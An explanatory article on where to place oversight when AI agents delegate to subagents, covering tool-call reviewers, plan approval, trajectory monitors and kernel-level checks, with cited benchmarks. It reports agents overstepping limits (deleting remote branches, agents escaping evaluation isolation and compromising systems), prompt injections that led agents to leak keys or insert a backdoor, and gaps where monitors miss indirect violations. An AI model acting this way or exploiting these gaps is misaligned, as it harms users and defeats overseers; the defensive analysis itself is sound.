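# Choosing the unit of oversight when AI agents call other agents

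## What does it mean to choose a unit of oversight?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each turn, the model reads the conversation so far and writes either text or a request to use a tool. The tool's output is added to the conversation before the next turn. People use agents to edit code, query databases, search the web and send email. Because an agent acts on real files and accounts, whoever deploys one needs a way to check its work and stop it when the work goes wrong. People or programs can do the checking, and the programs are often language models themselves.

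The unit of oversight is the piece of work that a reviewer judges at one time. It might be a single command before it runs, a written plan, or the full record of a finished job. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action as agents carry out longer chains of them. The document recommends human decisions at defined points, which depend on the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, alongside monitoring, batch review and help from AI. Choosing those points is harder when an agent hands parts of the job to other agents.

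### How one request becomes a tree of agents

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around it that passes its requests to tools, returns the results and applies the rules. A tool call is one action an agent asks its harness to carry out, such as a shell command or a web request. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses that cap the number of steps, the cost of each step and the running time. Many harnesses also confine the agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach.

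Starting another agent can itself be a tool call. An agent that divides a task and gives parts of it to others is an orchestrator, the agents it starts are subagents, and a handoff is the point where work passes between them in either direction. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent normally starts without the user's conversation or the files that the orchestrator has read. It works from a message in which the orchestrator summarises the task, and only its final report goes back. Subagents can start more subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation and with a general limit of 20 running at once. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has tighter defaults of one layer and six open agent threads, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* documentation. Even so, a sample prompt in that documentation asks for a separate agent for each of six aspects of a code change, from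 security issues to flaky tests, so a single message from a user starts six subagents.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to upgrade a payments library and open a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the shared code. The orchestrator starts three subagents. One reads the library's release notes, one edits the code and one runs the tests, and the job takes 400 tool calls. While writing the testing subagent's instructions, the orchestrator adds an order to delete an old test database, which the user never requested.

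Perhaps nobody meant any harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour: the agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. An agent can also make an honest mistake, such as assuming that a shared resource exists only for tests. Or the order may come from a prompt injection, which is an instruction that someone plants in a page, file or tool result to redirect an agent. In this case, the release notes would be a likely place for one. Anthropic's answer is to block the action, whatever the cause.

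### The units, from smallest to largest

The smallest unit is the system call, a program's request to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. One shell command that runs a test suite can make many thousands of system calls. The next unit up is the tool call, and the example has 400 of these. A plan or subtask covers a group of tool calls before they happen. It could be the orchestrator's instructions to one subagent, or a proposal that the user reads before work begins. A trajectory is the ordered record of one agent's messages, tool calls and results, and the example has four, one for each agent. The run is everything that all the agents do in response to one user request. When an agent works alone, its trajectory and the run are the same thing.

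Writers also call these records traces, transcripts or paths. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an execution path as a sequence of steps, each of which is a model call, a tool invocation or a delegation to another agent, and notes that the same agent may take a different path the next time it does the same task. A reviewer can therefore approve a plan in advance but not a trajectory, which exists only up to the agent's latest step. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), which is about testing agents, uses similar levels of tool calls, sub-task plans and full execution traces. It adds the state of the environment after the work, such as whether the test database still exists, regardless of which steps the agent took.

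In practice, the boundaries between units are not strict. Anthropic's automatic reviewer treats several shell commands joined on one line as one action. In Claude Code's Code Mode setting, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the reviewer judges the agent's code once before it runs and does not judge the tool calls inside it. An agent that makes 400 tool calls may therefore receive considerably fewer than 400 judgements.

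### What a check stops, what it reads and when it judges

Proposing to "review tool calls" settles only part of the design, because the phrase doesn't distinguish three choices. The decision unit is the piece of work that a check allows or stops as a whole. The view is the part of the record that the reviewer sees when deciding. The cadence is how often the reviewer judges.

The terms view and cadence come from Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They define a monitor by a view $V$, which fixes what it reads; a cadence $C$, the set of messages at which it gives a judgement; and a scoring function $f$, which turns what it reads into a suspicion score. If $\sigma_t$ is the score at message $t$, and $\theta$ is the threshold for an alarm, then the first alarm comes at

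$$t^* = \min\{t \in C : \sigma_t \ge \theta\}$$

and never comes if no score reaches the threshold. A monitor cannot raise an alarm at a message outside $C$, however suspicious that message is. Two of the monitors in the benchmark score every message that the agent writes, so they have the same cadence, but one reads only the current message and the other reads everything up to it.

In the scheme of Pramod and colleagues, the decision unit is fixed because an alarm ends the trajectory. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and a block stops only one tool call. The agent is told that the call was denied and that it should find a safer path, and it carries on. An interactive session goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A false alarm in auto mode therefore usually leads to a retry rather than ending the job.

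Auto mode is also a clear example of a gate that decides on one tool call but reads a long history. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, which might persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and tool outputs, which might contain planted instructions. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a similar feature of Codex, also decides on one action at a time, but it reads a compact transcript that typically includes tool outputs and the agent's visible messages. Anthropic concedes that without tool outputs, its reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found a job's identifier in a query or made it up. If tool outputs are included, hostile text from a web page can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

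The two products also differ in how often they judge actions. Auto-review judges an action only when it needs approval to go beyond what the sandbox and its rules allow. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review, and the reviewer judged the other 720 and denied 7. If the old test database were a file in a folder where the sandbox lets the agent write, Auto-review would never judge its deletion, however good the reviewer was.

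One product can also use several decision units. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and it normally cannot edit the source until the user approves the whole plan. When approving it, the user chooses whether to review later edits by hand or leave later actions to auto mode, so approving the plan does not necessarily mean approving every command that follows.

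### Gates, monitors and their errors

A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. A monitor is a person or program that reads what agents do and raises alarms. A monitor works as a gate only if it can stop an action before the action executes. *SARC* (2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents run, has a gate before each action, a monitor that can interrupt the action midway, and an auditor that compares the state before and after the action. According to the paper, the auditor "cannot prevent the just-completed action" but "can prevent the next."

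How much that limitation matters depends on the action. The code edits in the example go into a pull request, where a colleague can reject them a day later with little lost, so a late check works well. Deleting the database involves no such review step. If there is no backup, only a check that acts before the deletion can help the user, though a later alarm might still prevent other databases from being deleted.

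Gates and monitors can both make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a check blocks or flags, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous items that it misses. Suppose a gate judges 1,000 tool calls, of which 990 are harmless and 10 are dangerous. It blocks 99 of the harmless calls and 8 of the dangerous ones. Its false positive rate is 99/990, or 10%, and its false negative rate is 2/10, or 20%. Yet 99 of the 107 calls it blocked, or about 93%, were harmless. When dangerous calls are rare, a gate with a low false positive rate can still block mostly harmless calls.

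What counts as an "item" in these definitions depends on the unit of oversight. Anthropic measures the share of harmless actions that its reviewer blocks. Pramod and colleagues count whole transcripts, and a harmless transcript is a false positive if any message in it sets off the alarm. A 1% rate per action is different from a 1% rate per transcript, so we can't rank checks at different levels by comparing their published error rates.

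### The deletion as each reviewer would see it

| Unit | Number in the example | What the record shows of the deletion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System call | many thousands | a request to remove a file, or data going to a database server |
| Tool call | 400 | the command, with the name of the database |
| Subtask | 3 | the order, in the instructions to the testing subagent |
| Trajectory | 4 | for the testing subagent, the order and the command; for the orchestrator, the user's request and the order |
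| Run | 1 | the request, the order, the command and its result |

At the level of system calls, the deletion looks like many others, because test suites constantly create and remove temporary files. A path or a server address may be the only clue that this deletion is different.

The tool call is easier to read, but how a reviewer judges it depends on what else they can see. A reviewer who sees only the command learns that it destroys data, which is sometimes what a user wants. A reviewer who also sees the user's original request can notice that nobody asked for the deletion. One of the default rules in Anthropic's auto mode addresses a similar case by blocking the deletion of a stateful resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. But the deletion looks authorised to a reviewer who sees only the testing subagent's history. In a subagent's history, the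 orchestrator's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so the database looks like something the user named.

A reviewer of subtasks would see the order to delete before any agent acted on it, provided that the review covers the instructions the orchestrator actually sends. Approval of an earlier plan is no substitute, because a user who approved the upgrade, the tests and the pull request approved a plan that didn't mention the deletion.

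The testing subagent's trajectory is the least useful, because it shows only an order and an agent that followed it. The orchestrator's trajectory contains both the user's request and, further down, the added order, so a careful reader can find the mismatch. Pramod and colleagues call the orchestrator's trajectory the natural place to watch when someone has spread a harmful task over several subagents. However, it shows what happened after the handoff only through the subagent's report, which may not mention the database.

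Only the record of the whole run connects the request to the order, the command and the result, but someone has to be able to collect it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for coherent oversight across the chain. If another company runs one of the subagents, though, the operator may not be able to see that subagent's side of the work. Even a reviewer with the full record has to find one deletion among 400 tool calls, and if they wait until the record is complete, the database will already have been deleted.

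## Which rules can be checked one action at a time?

A reviewer can check some rules by looking at a single command. No reviewer, however good, can check other rules this way, because an agent breaks them through a combination of actions or by never taking a required action. The theory that sorts rules this way comes from computer security and predates language models.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping things

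Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far, but no access to the program's future steps or to other possible runs.

Schneider derives three conditions that any enforceable rule must meet. First, the rule must judge each execution (one complete, possibly endless sequence of steps) without reference to other executions. Second, the rule must not let later steps repair a violation, because the program might stop before taking them. Third, every violation must occur after a finite number of steps, since otherwise the monitor would never have a point at which to act.

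A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. If $P$ is the set of executions that the rule permits, and $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of an execution $\sigma$, then $P$ is a safety property when every $\sigma$ satisfies

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

In words, if an execution breaks the rule, there is a step after which no continuation $\tau$ can undo the breach. A safety property need not involve danger. For example, a ban on tab characters in source code is a safety property.

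The converse doesn't hold, because some safety properties can't be enforced by any monitor. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A breach happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing.

Gates on tool calls differ a little from Schneider's monitors, because they usually refuse one action and let the agent carry on. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a matching result for gates. Ray requires that a gate never let a violation through and never interfere with a run that would have complied anyway. Without the second requirement, a gate could enforce any ban by blocking everything. A gate can meet both requirements only for safety properties, and only if it has enough memory to tell whether the record so far is still acceptable.

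### Bans and rules about order

"Never push to main" forbids an agent from sending changes straight to the shared version of the code. A gate can apply this rule to each of the 400 tool calls in the payments-library job without remembering the others. It blocks a push to main but lets the agent push to a separate branch and open its pull request. Recognising a push is still hard. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if whoever writes it has identified every way to send one. Likewise, the gate has to catch a push made from inside a script as well as one typed as a command.

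"Test before committing" is different because the commit command looks the same whether or not the tests have run. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces agents' rules in the operating system, uses a similar rule as its opening example and reports that many policies concern the order of events or the flow of data. A gate can still decide on one call at a time if it records what happened earlier. This rule needs only two states. The job starts as "untested", a passing test run changes it to "tested", and any edit to the code changes it back. The gate allows a commit only in the "tested" state.

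In the payments job, the note has to cover more than one agent. One subagent edits the code, another tests it, and the orchestrator commits. If the editing subagent changes another line after the tests pass, a gate that relies on the testing subagent's report will still allow the commit, so the gate has to track the edits to block it.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a gate for rules of this kind. A developer writes the rules in a small formal language. Before each tool call, a solver checks whether the record plus the proposed call would still satisfy them, and if not, the model has to produce a different call. In a simulated shop, the agent must confirm a customer's identity before it opens an order. With DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's output against written policies, the agent opened an order for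 a customer it had not identified. Agent-C requires an earlier identity lookup that succeeded and returned the order's owner. It raised rule conformance from 77.4% to 100% for agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks.

The perfect scores match the theory, since these rules are safety properties and the gate has the whole record. But the scores cover only rules somebody has written down. The benchmark policy in *Tether* (2026), another gate that keeps a history, needed 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, and the paper warns that writing a realistic policy is tedious and error-prone.

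### The same request, allowed or forbidden

The classic example of a rule that depends on history comes from finance. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised the rule that a market analyst may not hold inside information about two competing companies. A new analyst may open the files of Oil Company A, Oil Company B or a bank. After reading A's files, the analyst can no longer open B's, but can still open the bank's because the bank doesn't compete with A. An analyst who starts with B loses access to A instead. Since one analyst may open B's files and another may not, fixed labels on the files aren't enough to enforce the rule, and the computer must keep a record of which files each analyst has read.

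Brewer and Nash add that this memory must be kept for each person, not for each process acting for them. Otherwise an analyst could read both companies' files by using two programs. Subagents create the same problem. Suppose the company in the payments example holds confidential documents from two rival payment providers, and no single job may draw on both. If the gate keeps a separate history for each subagent, one subagent can read the first provider's documents, another can read the second's, and the orchestrator receives both summaries.

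The history a rule depends on can also be a running total. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. With no guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task made no measurable difference (20 of 60). A guard that added up the disclosures reduced the number to zero and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs.

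Anthropic's rule against deleting anything that the user didn't name and the agent didn't create also depends on history. To apply it to the deletion of the old test database, the gate needs the user's request and a list of what the agents have created. A flat ban on deleting databases would need neither, but it would also prevent the test suite from deleting its own databases.

### Duties

Now suppose the testing subagent stops a shared payments service on the company's test server, and a rule requires agents to restart whatever they stop. However long the service has been down, the agent could still restart it with its next call. The rule is therefore a liveness property, meaning that any finite record can still go on to satisfy it. It isn't a safety property, because no partial record breaks it for good. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a guarantee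 that every request for service eventually gets a response.

Blocking can't enforce such a rule. The gate could refuse to let the agent stop the service, but that would also block every agent that would have restarted it. Ray makes the same argument about a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate can't reverse a payment once it has gone out, and refusing payments would also block those that would have been confirmed.

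A developer can turn the duty into a rule about order, so that the agent can't open the pull request until the service is running again. A gate can enforce that rule, which is probably the most useful thing it can do about duties. But if the agent crashes or runs out of budget first, it never opens the pull request and the service stays down. Schneider notes the same problem in commerce. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking a payment, but it can't make the seller deliver. Adding a deadline doesn't solve the problem either. If the rule gives the agent 20 tool calls to restart the service, a monitor can halt the agent at the twentieth, which technically complies with the rule but leaves the service down.

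The harness could also restart the service itself, or a reviewer could look for the missing step before work begins, and neither remedy relies on blocking. *CaMeLoT* (2026) takes the second approach with a policy that a security team's agent must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. The system checks the plan against the policy and can ask for a new plan before any step runs. That works for duties the planner can foresee, but an agent that decides halfway through to stop a service creates a duty that was never in the plan.

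### How often agents leave duties undone

*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how often coding agents fail in their duties and whether reviewers notice. It defines an obligation as a safety-critical action that the situation requires and the agent has not performed. For example, one agent added a "remember me" option to the login page of Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups, and stopped when the targeted tests passed. None of its actions were forbidden, but it had not added a check on the server to reject expired sessions, so an old login cookie would still work.

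The researchers first ran two models on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests code separately for function and security. Of the working solutions from GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, 80.77% failed the security tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then read the records of the failures. It found an unfulfilled obligation in 56.92% of all the working solutions and a forbidden action in 30.00%, and some solutions had both. The figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were 45.60% and 33.52%. The two categories are not sharply separated, since one could also describe the missing session check as the act of writing insecure code. The exact ratio is less important than the finding that omissions are common.

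To test reviewers, Feng and colleagues built a benchmark of 240 real trajectories. They ran agents on tasks from three software benchmarks and kept 5,684 valid records. GPT-5.6 Sol picked candidates and drafted lists of unfulfilled obligations, which two experienced engineers corrected. Before discussing their differences, the engineers agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of cases. The final set has 120 trajectories with an average of 2.83 unfulfilled obligations each, and 120 from the same tasks with none. Most of these obligations concern exposed data, forged identities, tampering with protected files, or access that lasts too long.

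Each reviewer received the task and the complete trajectory, and had to list what the agent still needed to do. The researchers tested 14 existing models and one of their own, ObligationGuard. The table shows six of the 15.

| Reviewer | Obligations found | Complete and correct lists | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 9.2% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
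| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.2% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 5.6% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 21.7% | 10.8% |

No existing model found even half of the obligations. Models sold or released specifically as guards did far worse than general-purpose ones, and Llama Guard 3 returned an empty list every time. Feng and colleagues partly attribute this to training that focuses on forbidden actions.

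ObligationGuard is Qwen3-8B, a small open model, further trained on 40,000 synthetic trajectories. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol first planned a task and the obligations to leave open, then wrote a trajectory that left exactly those open. A model trained on the same number of examples written without the planning stage found only 45.4% of the obligations. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the benchmark's answers and decided whether each reviewer's answers matched them, so ObligationGuard's score may partly reflect having learned what GPT-5.6 Sol counts as an obligation. However, people who checked 400 of the matching decisions agreed with 95% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself scored well below ObligationGuard.

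The researchers also tested whether these lists help an agent. They gave 186 SusVibes tasks to an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B. When it first tried to finish, they passed it a reviewer's list and let it continue. Without any advice, 6.5% of its solutions passed both the functional and the security tests. This rose to 8.1% when they asked the agent to recheck its own work, 12.4% with a list from Claude Opus 4.8, and 15.1% with a list from ObligationGuard. The share that passed the functional tests hardly changed (27.4% without advice and 26.9% with ObligationGuard's list). Even with ObligationGuard's list, 22 of the 50 solutions that passed the functional tests failed the security tests.

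This check happens at the end of the job, which is early enough to catch the missing session check but may be hours after the payments service stopped.

### Rules about information

Some rules can't be checked even with the complete record of a run. Suppose the pull request is public, and the testing subagent reads customer records to choose realistic test data. The company forbids anything in the pull request from depending on those records. If the subagent copies a customer's name into the text, a reviewer can find it. But the subagent might also give its example price in euros or dollars depending on where the largest customer is based. Either currency would look fine to the reviewer. The choice is a leak only because different records would have led to a different text, which the record of a single run doesn't show.

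The rule therefore compares possible runs. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about whole sets of executions a hyperproperty. Pandey and colleagues write this one, for any two runs $t$ and $t'$ of the same agent, as

$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t') \,\wedge\, D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

$\mathrm{low}$ stands for the ordinary inputs, such as the request and the code, and $\mathrm{hi}$ for the sensitive ones, such as the customer records. $D$ specifies what the agent may reveal about the sensitive inputs, perhaps only whether the tests passed on them. $\mathrm{obs}$ is what the agent discloses, and $\alpha$ removes differences that don't matter. If two runs have the same ordinary inputs and the same permitted information about the sensitive ones, the agent must disclose the same thing in both, apart from the differences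 $\alpha$ removes.

No monitor that reads one run at a time can enforce this rule exactly. Any run agrees with itself, so every run on its own satisfies the rule. If such a monitor never raises a false alarm, it can never raise an alarm at all.

Pandey and colleagues tested this with a scheduling assistant that may reveal which times are free but not why the others are busy. They compared two runs with the same free slots. When one of the busy times holds an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10, and when it holds a confidential interview, the assistant offers slot 11. Nine language models judged each action separately, over 30 trials. Eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked an action in three trials, about as often as it blocked harmless ones. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The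 researchers constructed this leak, and they found none of this kind in 80 scheduling episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the experiment is stronger evidence that monitors can miss such leaks than that agents tend to produce them.

In deployment, there is no second run to compare. An overseer could produce one by repeating the job with altered customer records, but agents vary from run to run anyway, so a single difference proves little and the overseer would need many repeats. Having a gate enforce a stricter rule, such as no public writing after reading customer records, takes less effort but blocks a lot of harmless work. Pandey and colleagues also suggest prevention, which means producing each disclosure from permitted information alone. In the payments job, a separate subagent that never receives the records could write the pull request, as long as the orchestrator's instructions to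 it don't contain traces of them.

Blocking can even create a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably, so 0 and 1 are both possible outputs whatever the secret is. If a filter removes every execution in which the output differs from the secret, the remaining outputs always reveal it. By contrast, removing executions can't break a rule that is a safety property.

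### Perfect reviewers and real ones

These results describe what a reviewer could decide from a given view if they never misread it. Ray separates rules that need only bookkeeping, such as a daily cap on transfers, from rules that need judgement, such as a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. Someone has to decide what counts as personal data, and any reviewer will sometimes get it wrong. Ray shows that for a given view and false negative rate, no reviewer can get below a certain false positive rate. Adding information to the view can lower that limit but never raise it.

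That guarantee applies to the best possible reviewer, who ignores whatever is irrelevant. A language model given a longer record may overlook the line that matters or follow an instruction that somebody planted in the record. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the reviewers always had the complete trajectory. Five leading models found 42.8% of the obligations on average when the earliest one arose within the last four actions, but only 25.5% when it arose more than 16 actions before the end.

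## What does a check on system calls catch and miss?

In a check on system calls, the operating system compares each request with a fixed rule. This makes the check fast and hard to get around, and a long record can't make it less reliable because it doesn't use one. But somebody first has to write the rule in terms of programs, files and network connections.

### How the check works

A program can't delete a file or open a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk and the network. Suppose the testing subagent in the payments job runs a script that deletes a file:

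1. The script's process makes the system call for deleting a file and passes the file's path.
2. The processor switches from the script to the kernel.
3. Before deleting anything, the kernel runs the checks attached to that kind of call.
4. Each check compares the process and the path with its rules.
5. If the rules allow the deletion, the kernel carries it out. If not, the script gets an error such as "operation not permitted", and the file stays.

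Sandboxes rely on system-call checks. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default sandbox on a user's own machine blocks network access and lets commands write only inside the project folder, except for the subfolder where Git keeps the project's history, which is read-only. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, lists operating-system sandboxes for Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, an optional one for Claude Code, and none for OpenCode, which relies on permission rules.

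When a decision depends on information that is only available while the agent runs, the sandbox can pass the call to a separate program. In Nvidia's OpenShell, as *Airlock* (2026) describes it, a small process beside the agent traps every call that involves a network socket and forwards it to a supervisor, which checks the request against the policy and opens the connection itself. *Sandlock* (2026) keeps calls to a separate program rare by having the kernel enforce every rule that can be fixed in advance.

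An administrator can also add checks with eBPF, which allows small programs to be loaded into a running kernel and attached to hooks, such as the one reached just before a file opens. The kernel first verifies that each program will finish and use memory safely. An eBPF program can store data between calls, so it can apply rules that depend on earlier calls. It can refuse the operation at some hooks, but at others it can only report what happened or kill the process afterwards.

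### Scripts and child processes

When an agent asks its harness to run a test script, the tool call may contain only the script's name. The script can start other programs, which can start more. A check on the tool call covers none of this unless the reviewer opens the script and works out what it will do. The kernel handles every resulting system call, and a sandbox's restrictions pass from each process to the processes it starts. For example, Codex's network rules apply to subprocesses.

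*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a case in which a planted instruction led Claude Code to leak secret keys with a single command, a network utility that its approval rules treated as harmless. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the leak, whatever the command was called.

The protection holds only if every route goes through the check. The same paper mentions an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used shared infrastructure to get around their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

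### A deletion without its reason

The kernel has no record of what the user asked for. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that is supposed to tidy up some code but follows a planted instruction and inserts a backdoor. A monitor of tool calls records that a script ran successfully, and a monitor of system calls records that a shell process wrote to a file. Neither record shows that the agent has stopped doing what the user wanted.

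In the payments job, the kernel can check only a path or a server address. An administrator could protect the path, but would have to know beforehand that this database matters. Blocking the address would also stop the tests, which need the same server.

### What projects ask of their agents

How much this gap matters depends on the rules people want to enforce. *ActPlane* surveys 64 popular code repositories that contain instruction files for coding agents. Language models extracted and labelled 2,116 statements from these files, and human annotators checked a sample of 100. Of the 2,116 statements, 1,361 were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something an agent does.

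| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement of reasoning or style | 17% | explain your reasoning first |
| The contents of files | 38% | declare variables with `const`, not `let` |
| One system event | 29% | never push to main |
| Several system events | 16% | run all tests before committing |

The last two rows contain the 607 policies (45% of the total) that ActPlane's kernel checks are meant to enforce. Only a small share of rules involve several events, but 81% of the repositories have at least one such rule.

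Most of the policies also leave out details that a kernel rule needs. Among the 1,127 that concern something observable in the system, 26.4% name the exact commands and paths. The others use phrases whose meaning depends on the project, such as "the test suite", or on the current task, such as "without approval". Of the rules about several events, 95% are incomplete in this way. An administrator therefore can't write one set of kernel rules and use it for every project.

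### ActPlane's rules

ActPlane has an agent read the project and fill in these details. The agent writes rules in a small language, and a compiler turns them into settings for an eBPF program. For a project in Python, "test before committing" would look roughly like this:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
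    because "Run pytest before you commit."
```

The first line puts a label on the Claude Code process, and everything it starts inherits the label. If a labelled process runs `git commit`, the kernel kills it unless the tests have passed since the last change to a Python file. The agent then receives the reason given in the last line. A rule can also use `block`, which refuses an operation before it happens, or `notify`, which only sends a message.

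Labels follow data as well as processes. A process that reads a file of secret keys picks up that file's label, and a rule can then block the process from opening a network connection. Because labels accumulate, the rules can end up blocking harmless work late in a long session.

An agent running on GPT-5.5 translated all 607 policies into rules that compiled, at about three cents each, which shows that the language is easy for models to write. But a rule can compile without matching the project's intent, and people reviewed only 100 of the translations.

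### How well the rules worked

The researchers tested 38 of the policies. For each policy, an agent generated two records of compliant work that came close to a violation and three records of violations. One violation was a direct tool call, one happened inside a script, and one used a command that looked harmless. Another agent then continued from each record for up to five steps. A language model judged whether the check had left compliant work alone, or had caught the violation and steered the agent towards compliance.

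| Check | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Compliant records disturbed (of 76) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model judging each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES (tracks data between tool calls) | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while the three checks on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All four did about equally well on direct violations, but the tool-call checks caught almost none of the indirect ones. Two thirds of the violations were indirect, so the benchmark favours a kernel check by design, and the overall scores are little evidence of how often agents break rules indirectly in practice.

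In the row without explanations, the same kernel engine still detected 75.4% of the violations, but the agent went on to comply in only 31.4% of those cases, compared with 97.7% when it received the reason. An agent that sees only "operation not permitted" doesn't learn what to do instead. Part of the difference probably comes from `notify`, which makes up 66% of the clauses in the full set of translated rules and does nothing if no message arrives. That would also explain why this version disturbed only one compliant record.

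Nearly all of ActPlane's false positives came from rules that were too broad. When the researchers showed the translating agent the 28 violations the rules had missed and let it revise the rules once, the new rules handled 26 of them. Since the agent had seen those cases, this is better evidence that rules can be repaired after a failure than that they would catch new violations.

The gains were smaller on complete coding tasks. The researchers picked 21 tasks, each with at least one requirement that a kernel check could enforce, from the 217 in the OctoBench benchmark. Scores rose by 9.9 points for meeting the user's requests but by only 2.8 for complying with rules.

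A larger test used 361 workplace tasks that push an agent towards something unsafe, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Before each task, a model wrote kernel rules based on the task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of these (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

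The 74% is encouraging, but the work in these descriptions involves the unsafe act, so the model writing the rules could often find the danger in the request. But the user's request in the payments job gives a model no particular reason to protect an old test database.

The 28 failures included harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, and changes made within another service, such as an edit to its database. In the last group, the model had written a suitable rule, but the agent reached the same result by a path that the hooks didn't cover. The hooks could miss the deletion of the old test database for the same reason if an agent did it through a database server.

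### What the checks cost

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of agent work by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown stayed within 8.4%. In *ContractWarden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested ActPlane beside their own kernel monitor and measured much larger slowdowns. On a virtual machine, ActPlane added 33% to 61% and their monitor added 12% to 13%. On a physical machine, ActPlane added 137% to 179% and their monitor added 36% to 62%.

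These results are compatible. Cui and colleagues used programs that do little except open and read files, where checking every call adds the most overhead. Agents spend much of their time waiting for a language model, and a few extra microseconds per call are negligible by comparison. I expect the overhead for a file-heavy test suite to be somewhere in between.

Restrictions also make the agent's job harder. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then with a short list of permitted network addresses, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the model, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. The restrictions made seven tasks impossible. In many of the additional failures, the agent kept working until time ran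 out or finished with a wrong solution. The agents received only ordinary error messages, so explanations like ActPlane's might have recovered some of the loss.

### Turning a judgement into a kernel rule

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a specification for systems that check agents' actions before they happen. It compares checks in the kernel, in a network gateway, in the agent's own software and in a vendor's product. Errico rates kernel checks as the hardest to bypass and as strong against actions that are always forbidden. But many actions are acceptable only in some contexts. Deleting records, for example, looks dangerous but is acceptable if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. A kernel check has no access to that request, so Errico treats it as a backstop and says that a product with only kernel checks doesn't meet the specification.

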